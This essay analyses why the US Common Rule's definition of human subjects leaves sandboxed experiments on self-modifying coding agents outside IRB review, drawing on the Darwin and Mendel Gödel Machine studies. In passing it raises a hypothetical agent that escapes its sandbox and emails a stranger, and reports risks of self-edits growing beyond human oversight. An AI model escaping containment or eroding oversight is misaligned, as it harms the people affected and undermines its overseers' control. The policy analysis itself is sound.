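# Why the Common Rule's definition of human subjects leaves autonomous AI experiments unreviewed

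## The Common Rule, review boards and self-modifying agents

The Common Rule is the US government's policy for protecting people who take part in research. Its formal name is the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes its version in the Code of Federal Regulations at 45 CFR part 46, subpart A. The rule is called "common" because more than a dozen departments and agencies have adopted the same text, so the same requirements apply to a psychologist with a National Science Foundation grant and a surgeon funded by the National Institutes of Health.

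Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) do most of the work the rule requires. Universities and hospitals usually run their own, and independent boards review studies for a fee. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, someone who works mainly outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before a covered study starts, the investigator sends the board a protocol, and the board approves it, requires changes or disapproves it. A university's president cannot overrule a disapproval. The board can also suspend or end a study if the investigator departs from the approved terms or if subjects come to serious and unexpected harm.

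Boards spend much of their effort on consent. According to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), researchers must normally tell prospective subjects the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. A board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. The rule also excuses some listed kinds of low-risk research from most of its requirements. Such "exempt" research still has human subjects, so it is distinct from research that has none.

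The Common Rule applies only if a project is research and involves a human subject, roughly a living person whom the investigators deal with or whose identifiable private information they use. An experiment in which an AI program rewrites its own code inside a closed computer system usually meets the first condition but not the second, so no board has to review it, however capable the program is or becomes. The definition reflects the harms the rule was meant to prevent.

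### Where the definition comes from

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. The researchers let the men believe they were receiving treatment while observing how the disease progressed without it, and they continued after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, after a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, took it to the Associated Press.

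Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission to work out ethical principles for research and made review boards a condition of federal health research money. The board requirement is worded narrowly, to protect the people in the study. *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), a law article, quotes the requirement from today's statute. An institution that applies for money for biomedical or behavioral research "involving human subjects" must have a board to review that research "in order to protect the rights of the human subjects of such research".

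The act also told the commission to separate research from the accepted and routine practice of medicine. That instruction made sense after Tuskegee, where patients had mistaken a study for care, and it is why the rule defines research. Both parts of the test that review offices now apply to computer science projects grew out of concerns about doctors and their patients.

The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, set out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who cannot. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. HHS rewrote its regulations around these principles, and in 1991 other departments and agencies adopted the core of the HHS text as the first Common Rule.

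The Common Rule then stayed almost unchanged for a quarter of a century. During that time, according to the Congressional Research Service, more and more health studies used databases, stored tissue and genome sequences, with no direct contact between the scientist and the person. The government asked for comments on a revision in July 2011, proposed one in September 2015 and published the final text on January 19, 2017. HHS lists two later delays, which moved the general compliance date to January 21, 2019. Regulators call the revised rule, which is now in force, the 2018 Requirements.

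The revision shortened some procedures for low-risk work and asked for clearer consent forms, but it did not broaden who counts as a human subject. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, a guide for the college's own researchers, notes that the definition changed only in wording, with "data", for instance, becoming "information or biospecimens". The 2015 proposal would have covered research on blood and tissue samples even after the donor's name had been removed, but the agencies dropped that idea. The biggest argument about scope in the rule's recent history was therefore about how closely a stored sample must be linked to a living donor before research on it needs board review. Research with no donor, patient or respondent was not part of the dispute.

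Review boards were not created to judge whether a technology is dangerous. When biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s and some worried about what might escape from the laboratory, the National Institutes of Health wrote separate guidelines and institutions set up separate biosafety committees to apply them, while review boards continued to consider only the people in the studies.

### Whom the rule binds

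Section 46.101(a) applies the rule to human-subjects research that a participating agency conducts or supports. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) lists sixteen departments and agencies that issued the revised text together. Besides HHS, they include the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and NASA, which fund a great deal of academic computer science. The Central Intelligence Agency follows the rule under an executive order, and the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024) records that AmeriCorps, the national service agency, adopted it in October 2024. A machine learning lab with a federal grant therefore needs board review for a project with human subjects, just as a medical school does.

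Many institutions go beyond what the government requires. A university that takes HHS money for research with people files a Federalwide Assurance, a written promise to follow the rule. On the old form, an institution could check a box to extend the promise to all its research, whoever funded it. *There Oughta Be a Law* cites an estimate that, historically, between 74% and 90% of institutions checked it. The agencies decided in 2017 to drop the option. According to a summary of the changes by Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, research without federal money would no longer be covered by the assurance or subject to federal oversight. HHS put a shortened form into use in spring 2026.

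Removing the box had a limited effect. The 2017 rulemakers observed that almost all institutions already required review of privately funded studies under their own policies, and they remained free to continue. At most universities, a professor who funds a survey with a foundation grant will still need the board's review, though the federal office no longer enforces that commitment. But such policies normally just extend the Common Rule to research regardless of who funds it. They still use the rule's definitions, so an experiment without a human subject falls outside the rule with or without the box.

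A few states' laws cover more research than the federal rule does, but they too apply only to research on human beings. Maryland requires anyone who does research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, regardless of funding, and New York and Virginia have their own review laws for some research that the federal rule doesn't cover.

A private AI company is usually outside the Common Rule, even when it experiments on people, because it funds its work from revenue and investors' money and no federal agency conducts or supports the research. A company that takes a federal grant or contract for a study with human subjects must follow the rule for that study. One that tests a medical product is subject to the Food and Drug Administration's own rules on review boards and consent, which apply with or without federal money. In 2015 federal agencies proposed extending the Common Rule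 to more privately funded work, but only to clinical trials at institutions that already received federal support for research with people. They withdrew that proposal in 2017, saying it needed more deliberation.

Any review that remains for companies is voluntary. *There Oughta Be a Law* gives examples from the 2010s. The genetic testing firm 23andMe sent much of its research to an independent board, Microsoft and the wearables maker Fitbit hired outside boards for some projects and reviewed most of the others themselves, and Facebook built an internal process. A company can design such a process as it likes and can stop using it.

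An experiment on a self-modifying agent in a company laboratory goes unreviewed for two reasons: no federal agency supports the work, and no human subject takes part. Removing only one of these reasons would not bring the experiment under review. A federally funded university laboratory is the better test case because its work already meets the funding condition, so the lack of a human subject is the only reason a board does not review it.

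### The federal office and the planned revision

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, administers the rule for research that the department conducts or funds. It writes guidance, trains and registers boards, holds institutions' assurances and looks into reports of problems. The boards, not OHRP, approve studies. Steinbrook (2025), who directs the health research group at the advocacy organization Public Citizen, lists enforcement among the office's activities but qualifies it with "rarely". The figures in *There Oughta Be a Law* support this. The office closed 15 compliance evaluations in 2016, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in the part of 2019 that the article covers.

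When the office does act, the consequences can be severe. In 2021 it received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Investigators found failures in how the institute's board reviewed proposed research, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The government halted HHS-funded clinical research there, and the restriction lasted until October 2024. The system is designed to respond to harm to people enrolled in studies, as it did in this case, so an AI experiment with nobody enrolled would not generate such a report.

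OHRP has shrunk since then. HHS dismissed its director, Molly Klote, in July 2025 after six months in the post, and her deputy took early retirement. An unsigned Puresource News article, which is not a strong source, puts the remaining staff at 10, compared with the 42 that advisers recommended when the office opened in 2000. It also quotes an HHS spokeswoman as saying the office remains fully engaged and capable. The office still functions; it replaced the assurance form in 2026 and continues to publish guidance for institutions that report incidents.

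At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Klote had built an online tool that asked investigators branching questions to determine whether a project was research and where it should go for approval. She was adapting it for HHS-funded studies when she lost her job. She told Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, that the work stopped because nobody was left to do it: "I was the branching logic." There was demand for the tool. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) reports that people who emailed the office between 2020 and 2024 often asked when IRB approval is required. For now, institutions answer that question with OHRP's decision charts and training videos, and with their own judgment.

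HHS has also lost its outside advisers on the subject. From 2003, the volunteer experts on the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) debated hard cases and sent recommendations to the department's leadership, which could accept or ignore them. Mondaq's *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* mentions the use of AI in human-subjects research among the committee's recent topics. The department terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025. Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R), a professional association for people who run research oversight, now hosts an archive of the committee's papers on its *SACHRP Committee* page. Review offices can still use the old recommendations, but there is no longer an obvious federal committee to consider a new kind of case, such as an agent that rewrites itself and then happens to come into contact with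 people.

The Congressional Research Service updated its overview of the Common Rule on April 10, 2026, and described the 2018 Requirements as current law. Two of the open issues it raised for Congress involve AI. One is whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse their identifiable private information to develop AI applications. The other is whether AI has made it too easy to re-identify records that the rule treats as anonymous. Both issues concern the people behind the data, and the overview does not raise experiments that have no such people.

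HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says that the department is considering changes to subpart A, such as clearer terminology, wider exemptions for certain low-risk research and more flexibility when investigators make trivial changes to a protocol. The plan is titled "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight", and its Regulation Identifier Number, the code the government uses to track a planned rule, is 0937-AA16. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, a university association, listed it at the "proposed rule stage" in July, which means only that the department intends to publish a proposal.

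The proposal had still not appeared by the autumn. On September 20, Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan, quoted the government's agenda entry and promised readers an update when the text was published. According to Gill, the department also wants to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure or inducement that can invalidate a person's consent. On October 28, *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), from another critical newsletter, still described the changes as plans. Long waits are normal at this stage. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that agencies frequently miss their agenda dates, sometimes by years.

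So the 2018 Requirements govern the cases that follow. Everything HHS has announced points toward fewer reviews of research with people, and none of its examples would extend review to research without them. "Clarifying terminology" could in principle change the definition of a human subject, but outsiders cannot know whether it will until they see the text.

### Self-modifying agents and the base experiment

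An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and using the results to choose the next step. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model, typically a large language model, which does the reasoning, and a scaffold around it. The scaffold consists of the written instructions, memory, tools and control code that determine what information the model receives and which actions it can take. A self-modifying agent changes its own code, tools or instructions, or in some designs the model itself, and keeps the changes that test well. Rewriting the scaffold's text and code is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the model, which involves adjusting its numerical parameters through further training but gives more stable results.

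The idea of self-modifying programs is older than language models. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only once it had a mathematical proof that the rewrite would raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to do. Many present-day agents skip the proof and instead make a change, run some tests and look at the score. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and removed the changes that led nowhere. A modern agent with automatic tests can work without that person. The difference matters to a review office because it may have to ask questions about any person who takes part.

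The base experiment, which the following sections use as their example, has no such person. A university laboratory has a federal grant to find out how far a coding agent can improve itself. The researchers place the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment from which it cannot reach outside systems. The sandbox contains a copy of the agent's scaffold code and a set of programming tasks, each with an automatic test that accepts or rejects a solution. The underlying language model stays fixed.

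The agent works through the tasks and receives a score. It then reads the records of its failures and proposes a change to its own code, perhaps a better way to search through files or an instruction to check its work before submitting it. The laboratory's software builds the changed version and runs it on the same tasks. If the version scores well, the software adds it to an archive, where it can become the parent of further versions. Otherwise, the software discards it. After several hundred rounds, the researchers compare the best version with the original and write a paper about the difference. They recruit no volunteers, collect no personal records and contact no one outside the laboratory.

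The experiment may still affect people outside it. If the method works, others can copy it, and the improved agent may be better at both repairing computer systems and breaking into them. A review board can consider these risks only if it has jurisdiction over the experiment, even if readers expect ethics review to be a general check on risky science.

The later sections change the experiment one step at a time. First, people supply data, either as programmers whose code and messages end up in the tasks or as paid raters who judge which version of the agent did better. Then the researchers open the sandbox and give the agent access to live systems, meaning networks, websites or software projects that other people are using at the time. Next, the agent deals with people directly, by writing to them or changing what appears on their screens. In the hardest case, nobody plans any of this. The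 laboratory describes a closed sandbox and the review office agrees that no board is needed, but partway through the run the agent gets out and emails a stranger.

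## The two definitions applied to an agent in a sandbox

A review office that receives the base experiment asks first whether the activity is research, then whether it involves human subjects, and then whether it is exempt. HHS recommended this order in its 2018 guidance on coded data. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the office can stop, because the Common Rule does not apply.

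### Why the experiment counts as research

The definition of research in section 46.102(l), published in the Federal Register in 2017, has two parts. The project must be "a systematic investigation", which can include development, testing and evaluation, and it must be "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This applies whatever the funder calls the project, so a demonstration or service program can contain research.

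The base experiment is systematic because the laboratory tests every version of the agent on the same tasks and compares the scores. It also aims at general knowledge, because the laboratory wants to find out how far coding agents can improve themselves and studies the agent on its own server only as an example.

Some review offices look for a plan to publish. Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual* tells researchers that they are contributing to generalizable knowledge if they intend to share their findings in a poster, a talk or a publication. This is a shortcut, because the federal definition does not mention publication, and a laboratory could learn something general and keep it secret. For a laboratory that plans a paper, though, the shortcut and the full definition give the same answer. The word "designed" in the federal definition makes the answer depend on what the laboratory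 set out to do, so the project is still research even if several hundred rounds produce no improvement and no paper.

The rule's definition of research excludes journalism and scholarship about particular people, such as biography and oral history; public health surveillance; the work of criminal justice agencies; and authorized operations for intelligence, defense or other national security missions. A university's coding experiment fits none of these exclusions. A defense agency that ran a self-modifying agent as part of an operation might rely on the national security exclusion, but a grant to study how such agents improve would be hard to describe as an operation.

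### The Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines

The base experiment simplifies a design by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine needed before each rewrite with a test on programming tasks, and they took from Darwin the idea of keeping a varied population. Their system starts with one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

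In each round the software picks a parent from the archive. Agents that score well and have few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent then rewrites its own code, as in the base experiment. The resulting agent attempts 10 tasks, and agents that do well move on to larger sets, up to 200 tasks on one of the benchmarks. The archive admits any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This proved useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that had scored below their parents.

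After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from the kinds of changes a human programmer might make. For example, the agent learned to view a file by lines instead of all at once, and to try a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt.

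Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvement depended on the model they had used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they moved both agents to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original solved 19.0%. This is helpful evidence for a review office because the researchers were directly testing whether their result generalizes.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) kept the archive but changed the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. In the Darwin design, each change is based on one agent's failure at one task. Liu and colleagues call this "clonal mutation" and add two alternatives. In "reaction-norm mutation," the agent compares its own records from different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In "cross-lineage hybridization," it studies how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled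 the same task, works out what that agent did better, and writes its own version instead of copying the code.

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why comparison should help. They model an agent as a string of *L* components, each either right or wrong, and a task as requiring *k* particular components to all be right. If *d* components are wrong, the agent solves a random task with probability ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*. A failure at one task shows only that at least one of its *k* components is faulty. If a second failure has the same cause, the fault must be among the components that both tasks need, which is usually a shorter list. The chance that an edit fixes something is the share of suspected components that are faulty, multiplied by the chance that a repair works once the agent has found a real fault. A shorter list that still contains the fault therefore improves the odds.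 The result depends on the evidence being sound, and real agent code does not divide into independent components, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Liu and colleagues' experiments also clearly support classifying the project as research. They used an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed 200 test runs. The agent's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. An earlier method that learns from single failures reached 73.3% and 77.9% from the same starting points. When they put a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot, it solved 96.9% of the full set of 225 exercises. They ran few independent repetitions, so the exact margins are uncertain, but this doesn't affect whether the project counts as research.

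Both teams took precautions. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access, monitored the code changes, and kept a complete record of which agent descended from which. Liu and colleagues used containers with no network access and gave the agents read-only access to the host computer's files.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent selected only for its benchmark score might pick up vulnerabilities or unwanted behavior, that the loop could amplify these over generations, and that the code could become too complicated for people to oversee. They found no harmful behavior in the agents they produced. Liu and colleagues point out that a bad self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants. They add that if such an agent had access to production systems, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse.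 Both teams mention that people could use better coding agents to write malicious software.

These are serious risks, but none of them falls on a participant in the study. Zhang and colleagues address participants in one sentence of their ethics statement, explaining that they did not need IRB approval because they had no human subjects and collected no personally identifiable information. Liu and colleagues discuss containment, misuse and bias in their ethics section but do not mention human subjects. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), which reports a newer experiment of the same type, notes in its ethics statement that the study uses public benchmarks and has no human participants, then discusses the testing and human oversight that self-written code needs before deployment. Authors write such statements partly because conferences ask for them, and no federal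 office checks them.

Neither Gödel Machine would have gone to an American board in any case. Zhang and colleagues worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and Sakana AI, and they thank Canadian public funders, a private foundation and a donor. The Mendel paper's lead author is at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and the team used German computing centers and had German and Chinese support. The Common Rule covers research abroad if a US agency conducts, supports or regulates it, and the agency may then accept a foreign institution's procedures if they protect people at least as well. Neither paper lists US federal support. When Zhang and colleagues wrote that they did not need IRB approval, they applied the American test to work the Common Rule did not cover. The base experiment uses their design at a US university with a federal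 grant, where the test has legal force.

### A tool for one laboratory's own use

It is harder to tell whether the work counts as research if the laboratory has no general question in mind. Suppose the laboratory only wants an agent that fixes bugs in the laboratory's software, and lets the agent rewrite itself until it does the job well.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025), a set of training slides from the IRB office at the University of California San Diego, uses the example of a chatbot for learning French. The project is probably systematic but not generalizable if the chatbot will work only for the person who builds it, and probably generalizable too if it helps anyone learn French. By that standard, the laboratory's private bug-fixer is not research.

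SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) addresses the argument that collecting data merely to train or validate an algorithm is not research. The committee accepted this argument where people will use the algorithm only on the original dataset. If the developers intend the tool for a broader community, or for data that nobody has collected yet, the committee saw no difference from developing a diagnostic test, which researchers must try on a sample of people before doctors use it on everyone else, and it wanted the same degree of oversight for both.

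Read literally, the part about future data would cover almost any useful tool, including an agent that the laboratory trains on past bugs to fix future ones. The committee probably did not mean to classify in-house software maintenance as research, since it was writing about tools built from people's records. The more sensible test is whether the developers want the tool, or what they learn from it, to apply beyond their own laboratory. A laboratory that intends from the start to release its agent, as both Gödel Machine teams did with their code, is doing research by that test. SACHRP only gave advice, so a review office may disagree with it.

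The disagreement has no practical effect in a sandbox, because the project would not involve human subjects as the rule defines them anyway. It matters once people are involved. If a team convinces the review office that it is only building an internal tool, the project does not count as research and the Common Rule does not apply, so the office never considers what the agent does to anyone. SACHRP's broad reading makes that argument harder to win.

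### Why the agent is not a subject

Section 46.102(e) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" does one of two things. The first is to obtain information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then use, study or analyze it. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information, which requires no contact with the person. The definition treats biological samples the same way, but a coding experiment has none.

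Researchers treat the agent much as they would treat a human subject. They manipulate its environment, exchange messages with it, record its behavior and analyze the results. The agent would be the clearest subject in the experiment if the definition covered any entity that researchers treat this way, but it covers only living individuals.

Review offices apply the word "living" literally. CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that a study involving only dead people is not human-subjects research, although other laws may protect their records. A historian can therefore read a dead person's intimate letters without making that person a human subject. The case for counting a program as a human subject is even weaker, because the program was never alive.

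The rule does not define "individual", but its provisions make sense only for human beings. Its example of a physical procedure is drawing blood from a vein. It measures minimal risk against the risks of daily life and of routine physical or psychological examinations. It lets a legally authorized representative consent for someone who cannot. A board would have to invent a meaning for each of these provisions to apply them to a coding agent. Being alive is not enough to make something a human subject either. Researchers study laboratory rats, but an animal care committee reviews that work under separate rules.

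A human subject must be a living individual, which includes a patient in a coma, and the definition has no test of intelligence or the capacity to suffer. An AI agent therefore does not qualify under the present text, even if it programs better than the people studying it or there is evidence that it has feelings. Some writers want protections for AI systems in their own right, which would require a new rule.

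The laboratory might use a second language model to play a customer who reports bugs, but that customer is not a living individual. SACHRP worried about a harder case, in which researchers combine large datasets and in effect recreate private facts about people. It asked whether this would allow research on "virtual subjects" that escapes the rule but differs little from research on identifiable records. If a simulation reproduces a real person's private details, the possible subject is that person, and the office would need to look at where the details came from.

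### The researchers who run the experiment

The living individuals in the base experiment are the researchers, who take part as investigators. In an answer dating from 2009 or earlier, OHRP interpreted "investigator" as any individual involved in conducting the research, and the 2018 HHS guidance is equally broad. A graduate student who starts the runs and reads the logs is therefore an investigator, as is the professor who holds the grant.

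Investigators can also be subjects if the study collects information about them. The logs of the base experiment may show who started a run and when, but the laboratory does not study this. If it began scoring its members' judgments to learn how reliably they notice a harmful self-edit, the same monitoring would also provide information about their own performance. Review offices have little practice with such cases. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) note in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that in medicine it is usually obvious who is on the research team and who is a participant, so little attention has gone to criteria for telling them apart.

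A self-modifying agent also does some of the investigating. It reads the failure logs, diagnoses the problem and designs the next change. It is still better to treat the agent as an instrument, like software that administers a questionnaire, which means the researchers who set it running obtain whatever it collects. The alternative reading is that information an agent gathers is not obtained by an investigator, because OHRP had human individuals in mind. Both readings give the same result inside the sandbox, where the agent collects nothing about a person.

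### Contact with people and private information

The rule defines an intervention as either a physical procedure for gathering information or a manipulation of the subject or the subject's environment for research purposes. It defines an interaction as communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. Kaushik and colleagues describe interaction as the weaker condition, because it need not change anything about the person. Their example is a clinical trial in which one group gets usual care plus an experimental treatment and another gets only usual care. The researchers interact with the second group but do not intervene on it, and its members are still subjects.

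Kaushik and colleagues also observe that "uses" is broader than "studies" or "analyzes". To qualify as a subject through contact, a person therefore needs, at a minimum, to give the researchers information about themselves that the researchers then use to further their project. The base experiment does not meet this minimum. The agent alters files in a sandbox that nobody else works in. The researchers send it instructions and it replies, which is communication in the everyday sense, but the rule requires communication with a human subject.

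Isolating the agent for safety also has a legal effect that the sandbox's builders probably did not have in mind. As long as the isolation holds, the agent cannot intervene on or interact with anyone outside. A review office should find out how complete the isolation is. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used commercial language models over the providers' connections. A connection that carries only requests to a language model does not bring a person into the experiment, but one that also lets the agent post to a public website might. The office cannot tell which kind of connection an agent has from the word "sandboxed" in a protocol.

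Without contact, a person can become a subject only through identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It is also private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily find out whose it is.

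The records of the base experiment consist of commands, code changes and test scores. They describe the behavior of a program, which has no expectation of privacy that the rule recognizes. The 2017 revision added the word "generates", which SACHRP explains as a response to datasets that identify people only in combination, but a language model could also generate identifiable information by reproducing someone's details from its training data. Zhang and colleagues promise to remove access keys and any "incidental sensitive strings" from the logs they release, so they evidently thought such details might appear. A stray telephone number that the researchers delete and never use is a weak reason to call its owner a subject, though an experiment designed to extract such details would be different.

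### The dispute over "about whom"

The phrase "about whom" has caused more disagreement than any other part of the definition. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of paying online workers to label text, points out that the rule never explains what makes information "about" an individual. Pratt gives the example of a survey that asks farm workers about their farm's policies on antibiotics. The survey is an interaction, but the answers may be about the farm rather than the workers.

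Many offices resolve the doubt by looking at the project's topic. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) created an additional ethics review for AI grants at Stanford. They report in *ESR* that boards like their university's do not regard a project as human-subjects research if it is about an algorithm rather than human behavior, and that most AI research therefore falls outside the boards' purview. A presentation on IRB review from OSF HealthCare includes a similar question, whether a technology is "human-focused", but also the much wider question of whether it needs data "from or about" living people.

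The topic test, though convenient, does not match the wording of the rule. Under the federal definition, the investigator obtains information about an individual, but the research itself can be about something else. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a blood pressure study in which scientists measure particular patients only to learn about a disease. The patients are still subjects because the measurements are about them. Northeastern University's version of the definition has an extra "is", so that a subject becomes someone about whom an investigator "is conducting research". This makes the topic of the research part of the test.

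SACHRP went furthest in the other direction. It considered a researcher who collects pictures of faces from websites to characterize human faces in general, with no interest in any particular person. The committee rejected the argument that such pictures are not really "about" the people in them. It believed that the drafters never intended a separate inquiry into whether identifiable private information is about an individual, and that such an inquiry would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. The 2018 guidance from HHS gives this view some support. In it, HHS tells offices to focus on what the investigators obtain, and its summary of the test mentions contact with living individuals and identifiable private information without also requiring that the information be "about" someone.

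SACHRP's position is persuasive for identifiable records. If a file contains a named person's private details, the risk of exposure is the same whether or not the researcher is curious about that person. The position would be harder to defend for information that researchers obtain through contact, and the committee did not claim that "about whom" has no role there. Suppose a member of the laboratory emails the maintainer of a benchmark to ask why a test keeps failing. The maintainer is a living individual, the email is communication and the laboratory uses the answer. Without the words "about whom", the maintainer and anyone else who answered such a question would be a human subject. Kaushik and colleagues' distinction between information about a person and information that merely comes from a person works well for both this case and the farm survey.

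The base experiment has no human subjects, whichever view an office adopts. Under the topic test used at Stanford, the project is about an algorithm. Under Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the information is about the agent. SACHRP's reading removes one possible reason for leaving a person out, but the definition still requires identifiable private information or contact with someone, and the experiment has neither. An office therefore could not justify reviewing the experiment by reading "about whom" more broadly. SACHRP concluded that much AI research would not involve human subjects, and referred readers to its separate recommendations on people whom research may harm even though they are not subjects.

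### Institutions and agencies that can go further

In August 2025, the University of Washington issued guidance saying that its review office had changed its reading of "human subject" so that some AI projects with de-identified data now need IRB review, because the technology might reveal whose data it is. The guidance covers studies led by medical school researchers that enroll the university's patients or use its medical system's data. Even this wider reading requires information about people, so it would not cover an agent that works on programming exercises.

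A university can also drop the human-subjects requirement altogether. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* policy requires IRB review for any research that uses AI or machine learning, whether or not it has human subjects, and adds that most projects may qualify for exemption. Under the federal rule, exemptions apply only to research with human subjects, so the university is using the board as a general checkpoint for AI. The base experiment would have to go through the board, but only because of Marymount's own policy, which the university could repeal.

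Under section 46.101(d), the head of a federal department or agency can also require research it supports, including whole classes of research, to comply with some or all of the Common Rule even if the rule would not otherwise cover it. An agency that funds work on self-modifying agents could therefore make IRB review a condition of its grants without changing the definition of a human subject. The board would then have to apply standards written to protect participants, although the experiment has none.

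## People who supply the data, the labels and the ratings

The base experiment uses a ready-made set of programming tasks and computes every score automatically. Many real experiments rely more on people. The laboratory might build its tasks from strangers' public code, let the agent study stored conversations between users and a chatbot, pay workers to label bug reports, or ask experienced programmers to grade the agent's repairs. The agent stays in the sandbox in all four cases, so any human subjects will be among the people who supply these materials and judgments.

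### Exempt research and research with no human subjects

A review office can excuse a project from full review on two grounds that are easy to confuse. A project with no human subjects is outside the Common Rule. An exempt project has human subjects, but everything that involves them must fit one or more of the eight categories in section 46.104 (HHS, 2020). If a laboratory adds one procedure outside those categories, the whole study loses its exemption.

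Kaushik and colleagues read the Common Rule as requiring an IRB, rather than the researchers alone, to certify that a study is exempt. Certification usually takes less time and paperwork than a full review. On their reading, a researcher who skips certification violates the institution's obligations even if the study would have qualified for exemption.

Three of the categories matter here:

- Category 2, section 46.104(d)(2), covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behavior.
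- Category 3, section 46.104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and who respond in speech, in writing or on a recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the investigator must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- Category 4, section 46.104(d)(4), covers secondary research, which reuses identifiable private information that already exists for some other purpose.

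Categories 2 and 3 also require a study to satisfy one of three options. The researchers can record the answers so that nobody can readily tell whose they are. They can show that disclosure would not reasonably expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Otherwise, a board must carry out a "limited IRB review" of only the protections for privacy and confidentiality.

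### Public code and text

Suppose the laboratory replaces its exercises with real bugs from open-source projects. The records contain programmers' names, email addresses and arguments about fixes. The laboratory does not contact the programmers, so they can be subjects only if it obtains identifiable private information about them. Their names make the records identifiable, but a programmer who posts code on a public site cannot reasonably expect it to stay private. The office should therefore find no human subjects.

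If an office is unsure about some of the material, such as a private email that someone else has posted in a discussion, it can still exempt the research under category 4. This category covers secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available, regardless of who made it public. It requires neither consent nor a review of privacy protections.

The result would be much the same if the laboratory used the public records to predict which named programmers write the most faulty code. That study would be about individuals and could embarrass them, but its source material would still be public. The result might change if the agent combined public information to infer something private, such as a programmer's illness. The laboratory would then be generating identifiable private information, which the exemption for publicly available information would not clearly cover.

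SACHRP doubted that the distinction between "public" and private information is still ethically meaningful. Social media companies invite people to share information to build communities, but also profile them for commercial purposes. People might share less if they knew about the later uses. The committee asked HHS to define public and private information more explicitly. Its concern applies more to personal posts than to code, which programmers often publish so that strangers can reuse it.

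### Stored conversations

Next, the laboratory obtains a year of conversations between programmers and a commercial coding assistant, so that the agent can study where the assistant failed. The programmers typed these messages to get help and can normally expect the company not to publish them, so the information is private. The programmers are human subjects only if the laboratory can readily identify them.

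If the company removes the names and account details before handing over the logs, and nothing in the text readily reveals who wrote it, the project has no human subjects. Pratt gives a similar example of researchers using a de-identified dataset to train an algorithm to detect bias. Conversations are harder to clean than tables of numbers because a user may paste in an email signature, a password or a description of a dispute with a named manager, and deleting the account number doesn't remove these.

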